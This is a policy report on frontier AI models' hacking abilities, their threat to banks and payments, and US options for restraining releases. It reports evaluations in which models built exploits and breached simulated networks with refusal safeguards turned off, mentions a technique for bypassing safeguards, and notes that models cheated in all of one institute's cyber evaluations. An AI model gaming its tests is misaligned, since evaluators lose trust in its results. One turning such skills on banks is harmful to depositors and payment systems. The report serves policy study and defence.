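# Frontier AI in U.S. policy: risks to finance and cybersecurity against the innovation costs of regulation

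## What is the dispute about, and who decides?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. During 2026 they became so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that U.S. officials began to treat each new release as a matter of national security and financial stability. The dispute is over how far the government should restrain these releases. Banks are near the centre of it because a model can use the same skill to repair a bank's software or to break into it.

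The question became pressing on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), ranks the model above all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and built an attack that would let someone forge security certificates and host a fake bank website that looks genuine to the customer. The library's maintainers have since fixed the flaw, but a criminal with the same model could have found it first.

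An official deciding what should happen to such a model has three options. The first is to let everyone have it, but then thieves as well as banks can use it to scan banks' systems. The second is to press the developer to withhold it, but that protects nobody once another company builds an equally capable model. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues report in *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out within weeks and scored slightly higher on expert-level hacking tests. The third is to back a staged release, to a small group first and the public later. Anthropic took that route. Its launch partners included one bank, JPMorganChase, and it gave access to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The United States has more than 4,000 banks. Federal Reserve vice chair Michelle Bowman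 said banks of all sizes worried about getting access, according to GARP, a risk managers' association.

### The terms

The official definition of a frontier model is relative. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* reproduces intelligence-community guidance that covers any general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on public benchmarks or similar assessments. A model can therefore stop meeting the definition within a year and still be as capable of attacking a bank as it was at release. This matters most for open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw because anyone can download the parameters.

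A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to gain access, steal data or cause a failure. An exploit is the code or method that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, or that attackers exploit before a fix is available. A patch is the fix, and the patch window is the time between a flaw becoming known and the affected systems getting the patch.

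That window has several stages. Whoever finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the software's maintainer, then waits 90 days before publishing the details, or until about 45 days after the patch is released if it comes early. The maintainer confirms the flaw, then writes and releases the patch. Each bank then has to test the patch before installing it, because a bad update can knock out a payment system. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out what the flaw was.

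AI has sped up finding software flaws far more than fixing them. Anthropic estimated that by 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. The gap is partly because the 90 days had not yet run out, and the company thinks it missed some fixes that maintainers did not announce. But several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

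Systemic risk is the risk that a failure in one place spreads until the financial system can no longer perform basic functions such as payments. A bank losing ten million dollars to hackers is not, by itself, a systemic failure. Banks and payment systems could be vulnerable to systemic risk because, as Aldasoro and colleagues point out, they are densely connected and depend on long chains of commercial software, open-source code and outside suppliers. The same flaw can exist in hundreds of firms.

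### The two cases

Those who want firmer restraint start from that shared dependence, because one flaw can expose many banks to attack at once. The Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates national financial authorities, lists AI's effect on cyber risk as the most immediate concern about frontier models. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, has told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (quoted in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, Martin, 2026). An attacker needs only one way in, so defenders must guard every system all the time. The developer collects the revenue from an early release, but depositors, other banks and perhaps taxpayers would bear most of the losses from a bad one, so a developer left alone will check too little. A release is hard to reverse, and impossible to reverse if the weights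 are open. On this view, a few weeks of testing is a small burden compared with a failure of the payment system, and only a government can make sure that every developer does it.

The case against restraint starts with the same banks. Their software already has many flaws, and the fastest way to fix them is to give as many defenders as possible the best model. Each week of review leaves community banks without it for another week. Meanwhile, criminals will continue their attacks, and Chinese developers can publish a comparable model that no U.S. reviewer has seen. A general-purpose model also writes code and helps with research, so delaying it because of its hacking skill delays those uses too. Large companies can absorb compliance costs that would put a small one out of business. In its June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026),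 the administration credits American leadership partly to its refusal "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Martin reported that by 1 September companies were issuing more patches, but nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws.

Despite their rhetoric, both camps want defenders to have the strongest models before attackers do. They disagree about whether a developer may refuse to cooperate, and about two factual questions: how long flaws stay unpatched once a model can find them, and how soon a rival will have an equally capable model.

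### Who can do what

No federal statute gives any agency a general power to approve or block the release of an AI model. Existing powers cover banks, exports and the government's own computers.

| Body | Powers that bear on the dispute |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads federal policy on the financial sector and chairs the council of financial regulators. Under the June order it also forms a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which companies join by choice. |
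| Federal Reserve | Supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that are its members. Runs payment services such as Fedwire. |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Charters and supervises national banks, and can order one to correct unsafe practices. |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Insures deposits, supervises state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve system and takes over failed banks. |
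| Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) | Brings the financial regulators together and can designate certain firms as systemically important, which puts them under stricter supervision. |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Regulates exchanges, brokers and investment advisers, and sets disclosure rules for listed companies. |
| Commerce Department | Can require a licence for exports of listed chips, software and technology. |
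| Commerce's AI testing centre (CAISSI) | Tests models under agreements with their developers. Cannot compel access or block a release. |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Gathers foreign intelligence and helps protect national security systems. Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models. |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Issues binding directives to civilian federal agencies. Can offer banks tools and warnings but cannot order them to patch. |
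| Congress | Can create new powers, fund the agencies and override state law, which lawyers call preemption. |
| States | Charter and supervise banks, regulate insurers and pass their own AI laws, within the limits that Congress sets. |

The June order defines a covered frontier model as one that the government judges to have advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA director makes this judgment, which does not oblige the developer to do anything. But the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced cyber skills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

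Congress created FSOC in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to watch for systemic risk, but FSOC can only study companies that sell AI models, not supervise them. It has an AI working group, which reported at the July meeting, according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of that session. FSOC can designate payment and clearing firms, known as financial market utilities, and eight are now on the list, according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the May meeting. It can also place a nonbank company under Federal Reserve supervision, but by statute at least 85 percent of the company's revenue or assets must come from financial activities, and a company that sells AI models falls far short of that.

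The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has most of the government's hands-on experience with unreleased commercial models. It was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in May 2026, when NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give it versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the models can do when safeguards don't limit them. The unit's new name matches the federal government's wider switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means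 for the Pentagon*.

Control over CAISSI seems to be moving towards the White House, so the statutes alone are a poor guide to who decides. In October the administration was planning to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. By November CAISSI staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The same Associated Press investigation, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. President Trump has also announced a "Super Intelligence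 Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

### The instruments

Under voluntary testing, the developer lets government evaluators examine a model but can still release it whatever they find. Evaluators usually get pre-release access, meaning access before the developer releases the model more widely. The June order allows for up to 30 days of this access before the model goes to trusted partners, the selected organisations that receive a model before the public, usually to find and fix flaws in important software. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that taking part could be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that declines risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its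 reputation.

Under mandatory approval, nobody may release a model until an agency agrees, much as with a new drug. A general scheme would need an act of Congress, and the June order expressly disclaims authority for one. Approval gives the public the firmest protection against a reckless American release, but it also does the most damage if the reviewers are slow or mistaken.

Export controls apply when technology crosses a border. They can slow a foreign competitor's access to American chips or models, but they do little about a criminal inside the United States and nothing about a model that a foreign company built on its own.

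A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. An American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates stockbrokers under the SEC. The appeal of such a body is its expertise and speed, but the worry is that the companies funding it will also shape its rules.

Liability applies after the harm, when a court makes the developer pay. It can change behaviour beforehand if developers expect to lose such cases. They have less reason to expect that with cyberattacks, because a victim would have to show which model the attacker used and why its developer should be liable for someone else's crime. A large enough loss could also exceed what the company is worth, so it could not pay in full.

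Security duties on banks protect the target of an attack without restricting the AI model. Regulators can already impose these duties, which work whichever country's model the attacker uses. However, a bank cannot patch its supplier's code and has only a limited incentive to look for flaws in it. Aldasoro and colleagues explain that firms may search shared software too little because the firm that searches bears the cost, while everyone else who runs the software benefits. They see this as a reason for coordinated scanning and information-sharing. Their argument is about firms that use software, so the claim that AI developers take too little care over releases needs separate evidence.

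### Federal policy before April 2026

When Mythos appeared, the federal government was relying almost entirely on voluntary testing. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, had used emergency production powers to require developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, and three days later signed an order calling for a plan to secure American dominance in AI.

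That plan, America's AI Action Plan, came out in July 2025. In it, the administration told agencies to find and remove rules that hold AI back, and to consider a state's AI regulations when awarding AI-related funding. The plan also gave CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models, in partnership with their developers, for national-security risks, including cyberattacks. In December 2025, the president issued Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

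In April 2026 the government had people who could test a model like Mythos, but no law let them require a test. Anthropic was already discussing the model with officials, and it decided on its own to hold back general release. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* quotes an interview in which Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, described this as an agreement to wait "until our officials have figured everything out". He had been asked about a meeting at which Treasury and the Federal Reserve discussed the model with the heads of the largest banks.

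## What can frontier models do to the software banks depend on?

One of Anthropic's main reasons for keeping Mythos Preview from the public was the model's skill at building exploits. Earlier models were far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The company was most worried that Mythos could turn a flaw into a small foothold and then join several footholds into a complete attack, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026).

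### What Anthropic found in April

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, tested whether Mythos and an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, could build exploits from flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws, so the test measured skill at building attacks, not the danger to anyone using an up-to-date browser.

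Another test covered about a thousand open-source projects. The researchers graded the worst crash each model could cause, from level one (a basic crash) to level five (the attacker controls what the program does next). Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher. Mythos reached level five on ten fully patched programs.

By then the standard benchmarks were too easy. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), reports that Mythos scored 83.1 percent on CyberGym, which tests vulnerability research. It scored 100 percent on Cybench, so that test can no longer show whether a newer model is stronger. Anthropic's researchers turned to real software and asked Mythos to find flaws that nobody had reported, because a model cannot have memorised those.

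In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an outsider crash machines over the network. In FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every major video service uses, it found a 16-year-old flaw that years of automated testing had missed. But a flaw's age is a poor guide to its danger. The OpenBSD flaw doesn't give an attacker access to the machine, and Carlini and colleagues think the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack. Mythos found a more serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and built an exploit that gave an outsider with no login full control of a file server.

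The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and also produced several dozen other findings. The user does not need much skill either. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

Banks run on general-purpose operating systems, browsers and libraries like these, not only on banking software. They also rent computing from cloud providers, which use virtual machines to keep customers separate. Mythos found a flaw in one program that enforces this separation, but could not build a working exploit. Adrian and colleagues add that advanced models can attack old code in specialised languages that few human attackers know.

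In April, Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of high-severity and critical flaws, which is its largest claim and the hardest to check. Human contractors had reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases. Anthropic assumed that the rest would hold up about as well. They may not, because the company sends its most severe findings for human review first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample. A severity rating also does not show that a working attack exists. Outsiders could not check the flaws themselves because more than 99 percent were still unpatched and Anthropic was keeping the details private. It did publish digital fingerprints of some of its evidence, so it can later prove that it had that evidence in April. The 530 serious flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers by late May are a more reliable figure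 than the thousands it claimed.

Some people suspect Anthropic of exaggerating, because it sells Mythos and a reputation for dangerous skill is good publicity. To test this, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos was a major advance in exploit development. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it within weeks, which also suggests the skill is real. Exaggeration is more plausible in the count of dangerous flaws than in the capability itself.

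Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos's hacking skill, which Anthropic did not specifically train, to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees the same pattern across the industry, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If that is right, developers will find it hard to make a programming assistant much better without also making it better at attacking software.

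### The simulated networks

AISI is the best outside check on the developers, because it tests their models before release and has nothing to sell. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each exercise tests one skill, but a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through by itself.

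The range AISI used in April, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos later finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also beat Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that had stopped the first version.

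These were easy targets. AISI had deliberately left a way in, nobody was defending the network, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

Zero Energy, the range that AISI used in November, partly addresses that objection. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with much stronger security controls and no planted route. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The work took five months. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in during every run they completed.

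| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones: weak defences, planted route | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower: industrial controls | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy: hardened, no planted route | None |
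| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11, plus one run cut short by a technical fault |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which most headlines cited, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI also saw the models form and test theories about the network and build their own tools, behavior it had not seen on its ranges before.

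Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out conditions that limit what the result means for a bank. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. OpenAI says it tightened those safeguards before the public launch, so a criminal with an ordinary account would get much less help. But safeguards can fail. In February, AISI published an automated technique for getting past even the best-defended ones.

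Zero Energy also had automated controls but no security team watching. This probably matters more for banks than for most companies, because large banks monitor their networks around the clock. Fifteen hours of experiments inside a network would give a competent team many chances to detect them. But an attacker could do much of the research on a private copy of the same software and enter the bank's network only when the exploit is ready.

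The last condition resulted from a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively began as an intruder who was already inside. The runs are therefore better evidence of what a model can do after a break-in than of whether it can break in. AISI plans to test the two separately. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

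Pass rates also need caution because AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A completed run therefore does not always mean that the model solved the problem as the testers intended. AISI still thinks the two Astra models can probably do more than it measured, and calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

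OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, and AISI says its tests support the rating. A model meets OpenAI's definition if it can either build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence for the second ability, but the evidence for the first is weaker. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports that the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges in tests on real software and hardware, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite", so some real systems still seem to be out of reach.

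In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve Zero Energy before 2027.

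### How attackers get in now

Another sceptical reply is that hackers rarely need new flaws, because they can log in with a stolen password. This reply has considerable merit. Adrian and colleagues cite data from the security company CrowdStrike in which the vast majority of detected attacks involved no malicious software, and the intruders instead moved through authorised routes and trusted systems. That category is broader than stolen passwords, but it still supports the sceptics' point.

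AI models can use those routes too. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Criminals appear to be doing something similar. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The weaknesses were not new, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

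The NCSC says the attackers mostly combined ready-made hacking tools with cheap open models, or bought access to commercial models from illegal resellers. This weakens one argument for holding back the strongest models, because delaying the next American release would not have stopped the attackers who used open models. Better password security and prompt updates might have stopped them.

But an attack can use both stolen passwords and new flaws. A password lets an intruder in, and the intruder then has to reach the systems that matter. Zero Energy, with its accidental head start, came close to testing this second stage, and the Astra models completed it every time. Open models may soon be able to do the same. AISI found in mid-2026 that the leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, open models will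 match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in the first half of 2027, and their users will be able to remove any safeguards.

### From disclosure to attack

Attackers have been getting faster since well before Mythos. Adrian and colleagues chart the average time between a flaw's public disclosure and the first confirmed attack using it, for each year since 2018. That time has fallen markedly, and the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of disclosure has risen sharply.

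The chart counts only flaws that somebody eventually exploited, so it does not show how likely an attack is on any given flaw. It may also exaggerate the recent fall. A flaw disclosed in 2026 cannot yet have a two-year delay, so if the data group flaws by year of disclosure, the latest averages will rise as slower attacks are recorded. Still, security companies also see attackers moving faster inside networks. CrowdStrike found that in 2025 intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another, down from 48 minutes in 2024.

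Frontier models could shorten the first delay further, because they can work out a flaw from its patch. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos could turn known flaws into working exploits before most users had updated. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system, forecasts that the time available for patching will shrink from weeks to hours (*Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, 2026).

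Security researchers found two flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. They reported the flaws to the PHP project, which shipped emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). But word had leaked early, and many site owners feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before the fixes were in place. Some, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

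Working exploits existed within five days, but the feared wave of attacks had not come. This may be because of fast patching, precautions at big sites, or attackers preferring to use the flaws quietly. Even so, some organisations restricted their own services to avoid an attack. A bank that did the same with online payments would cause part of the disruption it was trying to prevent.

Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. As of early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026), but Horne expected one within months.

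### The same skill in defenders' hands

A defender searching for flaws does almost exactly what an attacker does. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos read a program's source code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration attack. A second copy of the model then judged whether the flaw was real and important. The work differs only after this point, when an attacker uses the flaw and a defender reports it to the maintainer. Even the demonstration attack helps defenders, because a team with hundreds of flaws to fix needs to know which ones an attacker could use.

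Daybreak is OpenAI's equivalent of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's staged release. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI offers approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer hacking requests, and that OpenAI still monitors their use of it. Everyone else gets the more restricted version. Both programmes depend on the developer choosing the right users and on those users keeping their access. In July the ESRB described Glasswing as effectively halted because Anthropic had suspended access to the affected models, citing U.S. export controls.

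Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run. They cite the precedent of fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks it. Fuzzing did help attackers, and people once worried that it would mainly help them, but it is now a routine part of securing open-source code. Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers could have the advantage at first. The ESRB is more pessimistic and expects that advantage to be "decisive" in the short to medium term.

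Attackers may have an advantage over banks for reasons that have little to do with how capable the models are. Banks have to wait for suppliers and overstretched maintainers to write patches, then test each one while keeping their services running. Some of their older systems are hard to secure at all. Attackers have none of these obligations and can use an exploit even if it fails nine times out of ten.

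AI can help with some of this work, such as drafting patches and running tests. It does less to ease the shortage of people who can approve a change and take responsibility if payments stop. The ESRB expects the burden to fall hardest on smaller institutions, because specialist staff and security tools cost about the same regardless of how many customers a bank has. A community bank with the best model could find a flaw in its supplier's software within a day, but it would still have to wait for the supplier to fix it.

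## How could a cyberattack become a financial crisis?

*The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) cites a survey in which 63 percent of financial institutions reported destructive cyberattacks in 2021. None of those attacks caused a financial crisis. To cause one, an attack would have to stop so many payments that healthy banks ran short of cash, or make people doubt that their bank's records were accurate.

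### From a flaw to a bank run

Such a crisis would most likely start with a flaw in technology that many banks share, such as an operating system, a cloud service or the software of a company that runs core banking functions. An attacker who can exploit the flaw at one bank can try it at the others. Some banks lose their systems to the attack, and others shut theirs down as a precaution. Kotidis and Schreft point out that shutting down as a precaution can do more damage than the attack itself.

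The next step is missed payments. Banks send each other large payments over Fedwire using reserves, the balances they hold at the Federal Reserve. They rely heavily on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. Fedwire credits a payment as soon as the sender's instruction arrives, even if the receiving bank's computers are down, so a bank knocked offline can keep receiving money all day without sending any.

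Other banks then notice that money they expected has not arrived. They may not know whether the sender has been hacked, is insolvent or is just slow. Each bank's safest choice is to hold on to its own cash until it knows more, but that leaves the banks waiting for that cash short too.

Finally, customers lose confidence and withdraw their money. Customers of the attacked bank cannot do so while its systems are down, so the withdrawals may instead hit banks that still work, especially if people have heard that a bank was hacked but not which one. As in an ordinary bank run, those banks can take losses if they have to sell assets quickly to meet withdrawals.

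Protections at each step can keep a cyberattack from becoming a financial crisis. For example, banks can send payments by slower manual routes, and the Federal Reserve can lend to banks that are short of cash. A crisis requires several of these protections to fail together.

### Why corrupted records are worse than an outage

An attacker can steal data, disable systems or corrupt records. Security specialists call these losses of confidentiality, availability and integrity.

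Data theft is the type of cyberattack least likely to cause a financial crisis directly. The bank faces legal claims and embarrassment, but its payments continue. However, the stolen data can help with a later attack, because an intruder who has read a bank's payment records undetected knows which days an outage would do the most harm.

An outage is more dangerous because it stops payments. But everyone still knows what they own and owe, so the bank can work through the backlog once its systems are working again.

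Corrupted records are the most dangerous of the three. Suppose an attacker spends a month altering one account balance in every thousand. Once the bank finds out, it has to treat every balance as suspect, and last night's backup contains the same errors. Fedwire payments are final, so the bank would probably stop sending them until it had rebuilt its records. The corruption would then have caused an outage of unknown length as well. The Federal Reserve can lend the bank money, but a loan would not help it work out what it owes each customer.

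The British government plans for a similar case in *Malicious attack*, a Cabinet Office entry in the national risk register. In its worst case, an attacker overwrites the data of a single payment or settlement provider and disables a backup. The provider is down for at least a week and works only partly for a few more weeks. Full recovery could take months, with a strong possibility of permanent data loss. Martin reports that under the 2026 register, recovery could take years, and there could be widespread withdrawals if people stop trusting their balances. This is also why Andrew Bailey of the Financial Stability Board wants firms to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", or empty machines, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026).

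### An example with four banks

In a hypothetical system of four banks, Bank A starts the day with $20 billion in reserves, and B, C and D start with $10 billion each. On a normal day, A and B send each other $6 billion, A and C send each other $3 billion, and A and D send each other $1 billion. B, C and D each send $2 billion to each of the other two. Every bank receives as much as it sends, so it ends the day with the same reserves it started with.

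Now suppose an attack leaves A able to receive payments but not to send them. Suppose also that B, C and D each become worried if they end the day with less than $6 billion.

| Bank | Start of day | End of day, A cannot send | End of day, A cannot send and B stops sending too |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 billion | $30 billion | $24 billion |
| B | $10 billion | $4 billion | $14 billion |
| C | $10 billion | $7 billion | $5 billion |
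| D | $10 billion | $9 billion | $7 billion |

If B keeps paying as usual, it ends the day at $4 billion, below the line. If it sees the problem early and sends nothing, it ends with a comfortable $14 billion, but the shortage passes to C, which drops below the line instead. If C then also sends nothing, D ends the day at $5 billion, and $27 billion of the day's $32 billion in payments never happen.

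No bank has lost any money in this example. The four still hold $50 billion between them, but too much of it is in the wrong place. If A stays down for a second day and the others keep paying, C falls to $4 billion and B is overdrawn by $2 billion.

### What real payment data suggest

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022), in *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system*, ran much the same exercise on real payments. They called it a "pre-mortem" because it examines the damage from a disaster before it happens. An earlier draft (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) explains the method in detail.

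They started with Fedwire data for 2018, when banks sent an average of about $2.8 trillion a day. For each day, they deleted all the payments sent by one of the five most active banks and left everything else unchanged. They then recalculated every other bank's reserves at the end of that day. A bank counted as impaired if its reserves were more than two standard deviations below its own average for the previous 30 days. For a bank that ends the day with $10 billion on average, with a standard deviation of $2 billion, the threshold would be $6 billion.

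On average, losing one of the five most active banks for a day impaired 31 percent of the network. The draft estimated 38 percent, so its other estimates, which follow, may also be somewhat high. The draft measured the share by bank assets, and only about 6 percent of banks by number were impaired, but they tended to be very large. The top five send almost half of all payments by value, much of it to each other.

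Eisenbach and colleagues then varied the attack:

- **Hoarding.** When banks stopped paying after an unusually large shortfall, the share impaired barely rose, because hoarding rescues some banks while hurting others. But the payments that never happened could exceed 2.5 times daily GDP in the published version.
- **A shared provider.** When an attack on one technology company stopped all its bank clients from paying, banks with 60 percent of assets were impaired. This seems to include the clients themselves, so it is not directly comparable with the 31 percent.
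- **Small banks.** On 23 of the 250 days, an attacker could have impaired a top-five bank by hitting only U.S. banks with less than $10 billion in assets. On those days it took 24 of them on average.
- **Timing.** An attacker who knew the whole network and chose the worst day could do about 63 percent more damage than on an average day.
- **Duration.** The total shortfall grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion on the fifth. By then, about 37 percent of banks would have had less than nothing in reserve.

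The trillion dollars is roughly what the Federal Reserve would have had to supply to restore banks' reserves to the threshold, not the amount that would have been lost. The Fed could expect most of the money back if the records survived. If the records did not survive, some missing payments might never arrive. In that case, the draft estimates that the worst-hit 5 percent of impaired banks would each have a shortfall equal to at least 37 percent of its core capital, which absorbs losses.

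An attack would also do more harm during a period of financial stress, and a hostile state could wait for one. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025), in *When It Rains, It Pours*, found that changes in payment activity made the system about 50 percent more vulnerable at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic than in the rest of 2020.

An impaired bank in these results has unusually low reserves but has not failed, and on most days it could borrow more. The main scenario is too pessimistic in assuming that the attacked bank cannot send any payments and that the Federal Reserve does nothing, but it also leaves out withdrawals by frightened customers, which would make the damage worse. The study is good evidence that one large bank's outage would spread quickly if nobody intervened. It does not estimate how likely such an outage is, and its data are eight years old.

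### Why scale matters more than new kinds of attack

A cyberattack could become a financial crisis without AI. Adrian and colleagues argue that AI threatens financial stability mainly by increasing the scale of attacks, and less by creating new types. Human hackers with an exploit for a common program still have to choose their targets, because breaking into each one takes skilled work. A model that can do that work could attack many banks in the same week, using methods that security teams already know.

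The financial system copes well with one bank in trouble because other banks lend to it and take over some of its business. They cannot do this if they are all dealing with the same attack, so cheaper attacks could turn a familiar kind of incident into a systemic one.

According to the IMF note, if banks cannot keep every intruder out, their most important defences are limiting what an intruder can reach and recovering quickly. Banks can limit an intruder's reach by, for example, dividing their networks into sealed sections.

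I would not assume, though, that a shared flaw exposes every bank equally.

Banks set up the same software differently, and some will patch within hours. Adrian and colleagues accept that AI is less effective against systems built for a single firm. An attack would probably succeed at only some of the banks that share a flaw, and nobody has a good estimate of what fraction.

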